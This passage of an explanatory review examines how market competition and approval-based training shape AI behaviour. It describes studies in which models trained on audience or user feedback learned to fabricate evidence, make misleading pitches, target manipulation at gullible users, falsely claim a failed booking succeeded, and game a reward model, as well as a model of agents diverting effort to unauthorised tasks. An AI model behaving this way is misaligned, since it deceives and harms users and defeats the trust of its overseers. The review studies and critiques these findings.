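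Variety without rivalry is not enough either. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for the acquittal of an innocent defendant, 1 for that of a guilty one and 0 for a conviction. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without more information. The defence lawyer describes all innocent defendants and half the guilty ones as innocent. The judge, who acquits when the odds are even, then gets 5/3 on average. If the lawyers take each other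 into account, the judge gets 2.

Collina and colleagues also tested how easily the condition is met. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under a baseline instruction, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted mixture of the 100 sets of ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single set. For film ratings, where the target was the average score from real viewers, the reduction was over 70%. A plain average did badly, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them. These tests are weak evidence about companies, because rewordings of one instruction tend to err in different directions, while companies that all need revenue may err in the same direction.

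Real providers also serve many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that a similar guarantee holds if providers can tailor a model to each user, as chatbots with memory partly do, but can fail if everyone gets the same model. A provider may then withhold information from everybody to stop a few users from acting in ways it dislikes, and in some equilibria users learn essentially nothing useful. Adding one user with unusual interests can also break a guarantee that held before.

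All these results assume that the user knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from its answers. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The more often the chatbot was sycophantic, the more often she became convinced of something false, which almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. A user misled in this way might well rate the sycophantic model as the best on offer, and competition would then lead companies to supply it.

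### Why users may stay with a worse provider

Many providers care more about how many users they have than about what those users do. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) studies two platforms of this kind. Each commits to an algorithm that recommends options and learns from users' reactions. With only one user, competition gets her the best service any available algorithm could give her. With many users it can fail to do this, because the quality of the service also depends on how much data the other users provide.

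Suppose, with invented numbers, that the established platform's algorithm gives each user service of quality 0.7 when everyone uses it. A rival has a better algorithm that would give each user 0.9 if everyone moved, but only 0.6 to a user who moved alone. No user gains by moving alone, so everyone stays at 0.7. If the established platform offered less than 0.6, however, users would leave one by one. When platforms keep their data separate, any quality between the best service a lone user could get and the best service the whole group could get can occur in equilibrium.

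Making the platforms share their data removes this head start, but platforms competing for users then experiment too little. A platform learns by sometimes recommending an option it is unsure about. The user who gets that option risks a worse result, while everyone who sees the result benefits, so each user would rather leave the risk to others. In some cases every symmetric equilibrium falls short of the best the users could achieve as a group.

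Data probably ties users to one AI provider less firmly than it does in the model, where users choose a platform once and can't leave. In practice, people can try several chatbots in an afternoon. The data advantage also matters less if a newcomer can learn most of what it needs from other sources.

### Better models that serve fewer people

Competition can also make providers too much alike. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three providers and a question to which 60% of users need the answer "1" and 40% need "0". At first the providers can't tell these users apart. A single provider would do best to answer "1" and be wrong for 40% of users. With three providers, two answer "1" and the third answers "0", because that wins it 40% of the market instead of the third it would get if all three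 answered "1". Each user then chooses a provider that gives the answer she needs.

Now the providers learn to sort users into two equal groups. In one, 60% need "0" and 40% need "1". In the other, 80% need "1" and 20% need "0". A single provider's lowest possible error, known as the Bayes risk, falls from 40% to 30%. In the first group, one provider still serves the minority. In the second, a provider that answered "0" would win only 20% of its users, so all three answer "1", and no provider serves the users who need "0". These users make up 10% of all users, so the better sorting has raised the share of people badly served from zero to 10%.

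With m equally reputable providers and two possible answers, a minority gets served if it makes up more than 1/m of the group, so more competition helps. With six providers, the threshold falls to about 17%, so one of them serves the 20% minority and the loss returns to zero. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Raghavan's earlier work on generative AI, where competing models tend towards the same content and stronger competition can counteract this.

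The example also depends on users knowing which provider suits them. If they don't, disagreement among providers is less useful to them, and they may lose little when it disappears. The effect is therefore easier to imagine for tone, politics or taste than for medical advice.

### Reputation and the newcomer

Providers also lose business when their models cause a scandal, and large providers have more to lose. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer. Each company labels a share α of its training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one. A larger α makes the model perform better and behave less safely. A company suffers reputational damage if its model's safety violation exceeds a limit. The limit is stricter for the established company, because more people examine its models and regulation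 often targets the largest developers. Users choose the model that performs best.

If the average squared difference between the useful and the safe answers is 1, a company with unlimited data has a performance loss of (1 − α)² and a safety violation of α². An established company that must keep its safety violation at or below 0.36 therefore chooses α = 0.6 and has a performance loss of 0.16. A newcomer with no limit uses only the useful answers, so its safety violation is 1. Its performance loss shrinks with the number of training examples N, roughly in proportion to N^−0.34, an exponent estimated for language models. The newcomer overtakes the established company once its loss drops below 0.16.

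| Established company's safety limit | Its α | Its performance loss | Data the newcomer needs (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 20 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 220 |

The ratios in the last column are approximate because the theory gives only how fast the newcomer's data requirement grows. A newcomer can beat a company with unlimited data, and it needs less data to do so when that company's limit is stricter. Tightening the limit from 0.49 to 0.36 cuts the newcomer's requirement to less than a fifth.

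This can make users less safe overall. After that tightening, people who stay with the established company face a violation of 0.36 instead of 0.49, but people who leave face one of 1. The average improves only if fewer than about 20% leave, but in the model everyone leaves as soon as the newcomer performs better. The paper calls the result a race to the bottom for safety. If the newcomer has a limit too, it needs more data, and if the limits were equal, it could never overtake a rival with unlimited data.

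The paper covers only entry, and a newcomer that succeeds will attract more scrutiny as it grows. Its assumption that users don't care about safety at all is more doubtful. A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers has its own reputation to protect, so it may well pay for a safer one.

### What buyers can judge

How much users care about a fault depends partly on whether they can see it. Economists distinguish *search* qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from *experience* qualities, which the buyer can judge only by using the product. *Credence* qualities are hard to judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair may never learn whether the repair was necessary.

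An AI model has all of these kinds of quality. Its speed and tone are obvious within minutes. Users find out whether its code runs when they use it. They may never find out whether its medical advice was the best available or whether its code contains a subtle security hole. The same feature can be a different kind of quality for different buyers, since a programmer can check code that a novice has to take on trust. Even the size of the bill can be a credence quality. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that providers who charge by the token have the opportunity and a significant incentive to overcharge, and that the many smaller providers have less reputation to lose.

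In theory, competition can keep sellers of credence goods honest. If an expert earns the same profit from every treatment, he has no reason to recommend the wrong one, and customers can look for experts who price this way. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested this with language models playing both experts and customers in one-off sales. The experts set prices that were too high and did little to address worries about fraud. The customers recognised the conflict of interest and stayed away. These markets worked only when experts were liable for bad treatment. Without liability, markets between people did much better than those between models. The experiment is a harsh test because experts can't build a reputation in one-off sales, although reputation carries little information about qualities that buyers never observe.

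### Three predictions about faults

A simple calculation combines these points. Suppose that fixing a fault costs a developer k and raises the quality buyers perceive by p points, each of which brings in revenue r. The developer gains from the fix if rp is greater than k. Competition usually raises r because dissatisfied customers can switch to another developer, though it can also lower r by reducing the profit on each customer. Suppose k is 3, and r is 1 under weak competition and 4 under strong competition.

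| Fault | p | Gain from fixing it, weak rivalry | Gain from fixing it, strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers feel it | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Buyers like it | −2 | −5 | −11 |
| Buyers never see it | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The harm that the fault does to the user appears nowhere in this calculation, except to the extent that she notices it.

*Developers remove faults that hurt buyers.* Code that crashes or an agent that deletes files costs the buyer money, and she can tell which product was responsible. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) supports this prediction with a model in which competing firms use a language model from a single provider. It lowers their production costs but sometimes causes accidents that the firms have to pay for. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, presumably because a firm with fewer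 accidents can take business from its rivals. The prediction would be wrong if successive models kept faults that customers complained about and developers knew how to fix.

*Competition preserves faults that buyers like.* Flattery is the obvious candidate. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) explains how people can keep choosing something they would reject on reflection. In its model, each user has an impulsive system and a considered one. If the next item on a platform appeals to the impulsive system, the user continues automatically, without the considered system deciding whether to stop. More time on the platform can therefore mean that users are better off, or that they are making more of their decisions on impulse.

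Rivalry can make this worse by making restraint less profitable. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which Instagram's rivals switch to more addictive content, which keeps people on a platform longer but attracts fewer new visits. Instagram's most profitable policy then becomes more addictive too. Some faults that users like do little harm, however. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a sycophantic chatbot still made the average participant's choices less polarised. The theory predicts only that competition won't remove such faults, and it would be wrong if users regularly left flattering models for blunter ones.

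*Competition for users gives developers no reason to fix faults that nobody sees.* If p is zero, no amount of competition makes it worthwhile to remove a hidden security hole or a habit of cheating where nobody checks. Such faults can still change by accident when they are linked to something buyers notice, just as accuracy collapsed in the toy market that rewarded only short answers. A steady decline in unseen faults across the industry would therefore suggest either such a link or some pressure other than customers' choices, such as regulation or the developers' own standards.

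Journalists, auditors and public rankings can reveal an unseen fault to buyers, which raises p above zero. But buyers respond to what they notice, so a developer can also win them back by making the fault harder to notice. If hiding a fault costs 1 and fixing it costs 3, hiding it is more profitable until someone looks more closely.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Some faults in a model harm only third parties. A model that helps a customer write convincing scams may suit that customer well. The victims didn't choose the model and can't punish its maker by switching to another, so competition for users doesn't protect them. It may even work against them, since a safeguard that protects third parties can make the product less useful to the customer.

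Companies can harm each other in the same way. If one company's risky use of AI damages many others, that company bears only part of the loss, so companies face a collective action problem like the one in the race models.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds a model of a whole economy around this problem. Firms hand computing capacity A to AI agents, which can divert an amount b from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. An agent chooses b to maximise

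m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit from the useful work, f is the score from the unauthorised task and m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep. The more agents divert across the economy, the likelier a common disaster becomes and the lower m falls.

Prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable at the margin and gives agents more reason to do it. The risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because it reduces the reward for useful work but not the score from the unauthorised task. An economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. To gauge which is more likely, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with relatively little diversion, but such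 estimates are weak evidence.

Firms in the model take the risk of disaster as given because no single firm affects it noticeably. Under the paper's main assumptions, they therefore install too much AI capacity, and a small cut by all of them would leave people better off. In a version with two industries, one industry can instead invest too little. Spending more on checking the agents doesn't always help, because it raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable. A small shift of spending from capacity to checking can raise welfare if all firms make it together, but a firm that made it alone would barely change the risk it faces.

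## Training experiments: models optimised for sales, votes and approval

In theory, competition will preserve a fault that buyers like. The theory doesn't cover whether rewarding a model for pleasing people creates such faults. Researchers have tested this by training models to win an audience's approval and measuring what else changes.

### What human raters reward

The early evidence came from *preference data*, records of which of two answers a person liked better, which developers use to build reward signals. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed a public set of these records from Anthropic. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. It predicted 71.3% of unseen pairs correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter AI model trained on the same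 data. Other things being equal, raters preferred the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

This made raters' approval the obvious explanation for sycophancy. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and the analysis didn't measure how much training on these choices changes a model. Two papers from 2026 address these points.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines Anthropic's data and two other collections, this time accounting for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can therefore reward flattery on some topics but not others.

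*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy with three benchmarks at successive stages in the training of several open models. Much of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. It came from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and from *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training often changed it little or not at all. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets were sets of example answers, which also made up far more of the training material than preference data did.

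These results shift some of the responsibility from raters to the developers who choose the examples. But they concern ordinary preference training, and a developer that optimises heavily for a single measure of approval may get a different result, as Meta did when it rewarded its model for heart reactions.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models directly on an audience's choices. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

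El and Zou used two models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography. Each audience member read competing texts and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like.

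The researchers tried two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the texts that the audience chose. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict what the audience thought of them. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content by answering a fixed question about each one.

In the table below, the gain is how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The other columns give the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged before and after training, with the relative change in brackets.

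| Sales | Gain | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57.1%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% (+5.7%) |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |

| Elections | Gain | Disinformation | Populism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% (+22.3%) | 26.7% → 30.0% (+12.5%) |
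| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% (+26.8%) | 26.7% → 29.9% (+11.9%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% (+26.2%) | 23.0% → 24.4% (+6.2%) |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% (+26.2%) | 23.0% → 25.0% (+8.5%) |

| Social media | Gain | Disinformation | Encouraging unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% (+139.2%) | 1.6% → 1.7% (+5.6%) |
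| Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% (+188.6%) | 1.6% → 1.9% (+16.3%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% (−14.7%) | 1.0% → 1.2% (+26.5%) |
| Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% (−28.9%) | 1.0% → 1.4% (+39.8%) |

Harmful content increased in 18 of these 20 comparisons. The exceptions are Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while their disinformation fell.

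The paper's abstract misleadingly combines figures from different training methods and, in one case, different models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both are Llama's results, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, which are Qwen's results under the other method. Llama's own increases were 26.2% and 8.5%, so the pairing understates the rise in disinformation and overstates the rise in populism. The social media figures come from a single model and method, but that combination had by far the largest rise in disinformation. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared in 2026, has the same figures.

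"Increase in sales" is also a generous description. The simulated customers had to buy one of two products, with no option to buy neither, so a gain of 6.3 percentage points means the trained model won 56.3% of the contests.

Some of the increases are too small to support firm conclusions. The published rates imply about 1,024 sales pitches in each of three runs, so Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from roughly 70 flagged pitches to 80 across all three. The untrained model's rates were 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, and the trained model's were 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%, so most of the rise comes from one low starting figure. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported, since all three runs under text feedback gave rates between 4.7% and 4.9%, compared with at most 1.8% before training.

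The sales results also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain in which honesty is traded for sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most under the method that brought it almost no extra sales. Under text feedback, Llama's sales rose by 5.9 points, but the share of its pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misleading rose by only about 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would explain only about 0.3 points of the gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Dishonesty may have come with a more promotional style, as poor arithmetic came with short answers in the toy market.

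El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populism rose again for both models, but harmful content increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons, and election disinformation did not change on average. Training was still about as effective at winning over the audience, so its success cannot have depended on all of these behaviours increasing.

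### What simulated audiences and AI graders can establish

El and Zou also tested their product descriptions on people. They showed 49 pairs to two groups, with 19 valid respondents in each, and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. Respondents chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its result with the simulated customers.

If all 925 answers were independent, chance would produce a result this far from 50% about once in 6,000 tries. But around 19 people judged each pair, and they may have agreed because one text was plainly better. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same pair, the p-value would be about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

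The check supports the claim that the training transfers to real buyers but provides almost no evidence about deception. GPT-4o had flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches, and at that rate only about one of the 49 texts would be misleading. People may have liked the trained model's texts for reasons unrelated to deception.

The AI grader also has limitations. It tests for disinformation by checking whether a text contains numbers missing from the source. This correctly catches a post that raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80, but it would also flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a lie without numbers. Its test for populism looks for phrases such as "take back", which many people would consider ordinary politics.

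The researchers checked 20 texts by hand for each type of harm. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for misrepresentation and 16 of the 20 for encouraging unsafe acts. This agreement is more reassuring for common faults than for rare ones. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 1% of honest pitches, it would produce as many flags as it reported for the untrained Qwen. A constant error rate couldn't produce an increase after training, but the rate might rise if training made the writing more enthusiastic.

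Experiments with simulated audiences can show that rewarding popularity is sometimes enough to make a model less honest, even when its instructions forbid dishonesty, but they can't show how often this happens in real markets. A real customer can return a phone case falsely described as silicone, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future, whereas the simulated customers chose once and never saw the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications, but they also point out that shoppers may increasingly let AI agents buy for them, in which case a simulated buyer would be a fairly realistic test.

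### Persuading a juror

No independent replication of *Moloch's Bargain* seems to have appeared, but a related experiment measures fabrication better. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of the prosecutor's three messages. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the increase in that probability, and an AI grader could check the prosecutor's claims against the list.

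Training made the prosecutor models much more persuasive. A stubborn juror started at a 10% probability of conviction. The four-billion-parameter model raised this by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the average increase grew from 37 points to 86. Fabricated claims rose too, from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

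The smaller model learned to use false information more often against a stubborn juror than against a neutral one. It ended up doing so in 73% of trials when trained against the neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials when trained against the stubborn juror. Similarly, a doubtful customer may give a seller more reason to invent evidence if the customer can't check it.

To find the cause, Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the instructions used. Misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure to change one's belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success. The reward therefore favoured persuasive tactics whether or not they were honest, and training could reinforce whichever tactics worked and were easiest to find.

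Some of the fabrications were not deliberate lies. The researchers asked the prosecutor models whether invented claims from earlier trials were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same claims as false, especially when answering as prosecutor. A company that looked only for deliberate lies could therefore miss many of the fabrications.

The juror was an AI model, and perhaps an unusually gullible one. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) tested trained models on people and found smaller effects. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive material increased a model's effect on participants' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but a further stage of preference training produced no measurable increase. The researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, and they studied persuasion rather than honesty. Still, the result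 suggests that further preference training doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive.

### Telling users apart

A chatbot can also earn approval by treating each user differently, whereas a sales pitch or court speech addresses one audience with one aim. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later partly blamed similar ratings for ChatGPT's flattery.

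The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model held conversations, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst-rated ones. They did this for four kinds of conversation, repeating the rounds until user satisfaction stopped rising.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
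|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
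| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well outside the third situation. Similar training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and at first all their simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Most real people in distress presumably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Those whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while the independent users did not.

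Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to the rest. The user descriptions made the two groups fairly easy to tell apart, but the result persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility. A real chatbot with memory could pick up similar clues from earlier conversations.

Selection after training may miss this problem, because a model that behaves well with 98% of users may have excellent average results in an A/B test. Existing safety tests were not much better at finding it. On two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores.

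Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before answering. The model nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes after misreading the situation. They call this motivated reasoning, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The study used no real users, partly because repeatedly exposing people to such models would be unethical. Its strongest result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers, which is more plausible than a whole population doing so. The size of that minority is unknown for any particular product.

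### Training on engagement at Meta

Meta has trained on real users' behaviour at a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which Meta measured by *breadth* (how regularly users engaged with the characters) and *depth* (how much they engaged, counting only users who engaged at all).

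Most of the reward came from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging the answers were. Meta also predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select example answers for training. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight successive versions on randomly chosen users for a week each.

Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The exception, version 12, increased breadth by only 0.05% and reduced depth by 2.9%, even though it had looked like a great success beforehand. Meta's reward model, which predicted which answers people would prefer, scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, compared with the normal 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from Meta's internal testers, it scored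 version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons.

Version 12 had learned to write responses that scored well on the reward model rather than ones that users liked. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. Live testing was useful here because it showed that the measured gain was not a real improvement. But the same test would favour a fault that kept people talking, and a week is too short to reveal slow harm such as growing dependence.

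Training for engagement can also remove faults that users notice. The share of answers that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. This fits the theory, but Meta's annotators worked on that problem directly, so the drop wasn't due to customer pressure alone.

In Meta's experiment with hearts, the program that predicted hearts gave some justified refusals low scores, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried to filter out this bias, with only marginal success. The program was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Training on its scores made the chatbot more cheerful and roughly halved the number of follow-up questions it asked. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may have the least chance to check whether an answer was good for them.

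### Remedies tried in training

Telling a model to behave honestly is the easiest remedy to apply, but it seems to be among the least effective. El and Zou's models became less accurate despite instructions to stay faithful to their sources. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models definitions of permitted and forbidden tactics. Before training, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion continued. The models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their written reasoning but still used it in their speeches.

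Good examples help more, but their effect also fades. The researchers fine-tuned the prosecutors on 614 clean conversations before rewarding them for persuasion. When the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, the smaller prosecutor initially used 45% fewer forbidden tactics. Both prosecutors then became less honest, but they stayed more honest than models without this fine-tuning.

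Developers can instead remove bad conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini veto conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed much of the obviously bad material, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

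In the therapy task, Williams and colleagues drew up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets, but the harmful behaviour barely declined. The models' scores on public benchmarks improved, so a developer relying on those scores could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Teaching a model to recognise falsehoods didn't make it honest either. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor models to identify fabricated evidence. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before because the reward for persuasion had not changed.

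Changing the reward worked best. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic that a grader found in a trial. Fabrication then increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty reduced the number of forbidden tactics by more than half for both models. The reductions were 72% and 60% when the penalty was combined with GPT-5.4-mini's examples.

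The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. One reason may be that it counted types of tactic rather than individual lies, so after the first fabrication, further ones added no penalty. The same AI model decided the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the apparent progress could be the prosecutors learning tactics that the model fails to detect. For Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. They expect this to let the chatbot say goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but not on every turn.

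Training for honesty also limited the prosecutors' gains in persuasiveness. Under the original reward, persuasiveness rose by about three quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. With the penalty alone, it rose by only 27% and 26%. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples recovered some of the loss, especially for the larger model, but a company that sold the more honest version would still be offering a less persuasive product.

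## Experiments on users: what people prefer and come back to

Most of the audiences in the training experiments were simulated. Real users can reward a chatbot by liking its answer, saying they will use it again, or actually returning. None of these means that they will be better off months later, which is much harder to measure. Most experiments on users cover a single session and record what people liked and what they said they would do.

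### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check a chatbot against. They focused on *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than agreeing with a factual claim. A chatbot can do this while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

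The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They chose only forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A language model then identified the answers that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action, and the endorsement rate is the share of these that affirmed it.

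According to the paper, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. On general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. The models also endorsed 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the harmful acts. Averaging 48, 51 and 47 gives 49, but this treats the human rate as zero for the last two sets. For the forum posts, it was zero only because the researchers had selected posts that readers condemned.

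The rates also leave out every answer that didn't explicitly take a side. A typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a 47% endorsement rate means it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten, which is still a lot for statements about deception and crime.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In each dispute, readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of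 the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as commercial systems did, and another to disagree.

The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
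| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to do so after flattering replies. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted its source more, and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

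The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, and it produced the smallest effects. It is also the only one in which nobody had established that the participant was in the wrong, so the chatbot may have been right to reassure some participants.

A larger problem is that the experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, with no neutral condition. The researchers did try neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Without a neutral condition, we can't tell whether flattery made people less willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice, or whether criticism made them more willing. The gap in ratings is also between two extremes, so users might mind tactful disagreement much less than plain disapproval.

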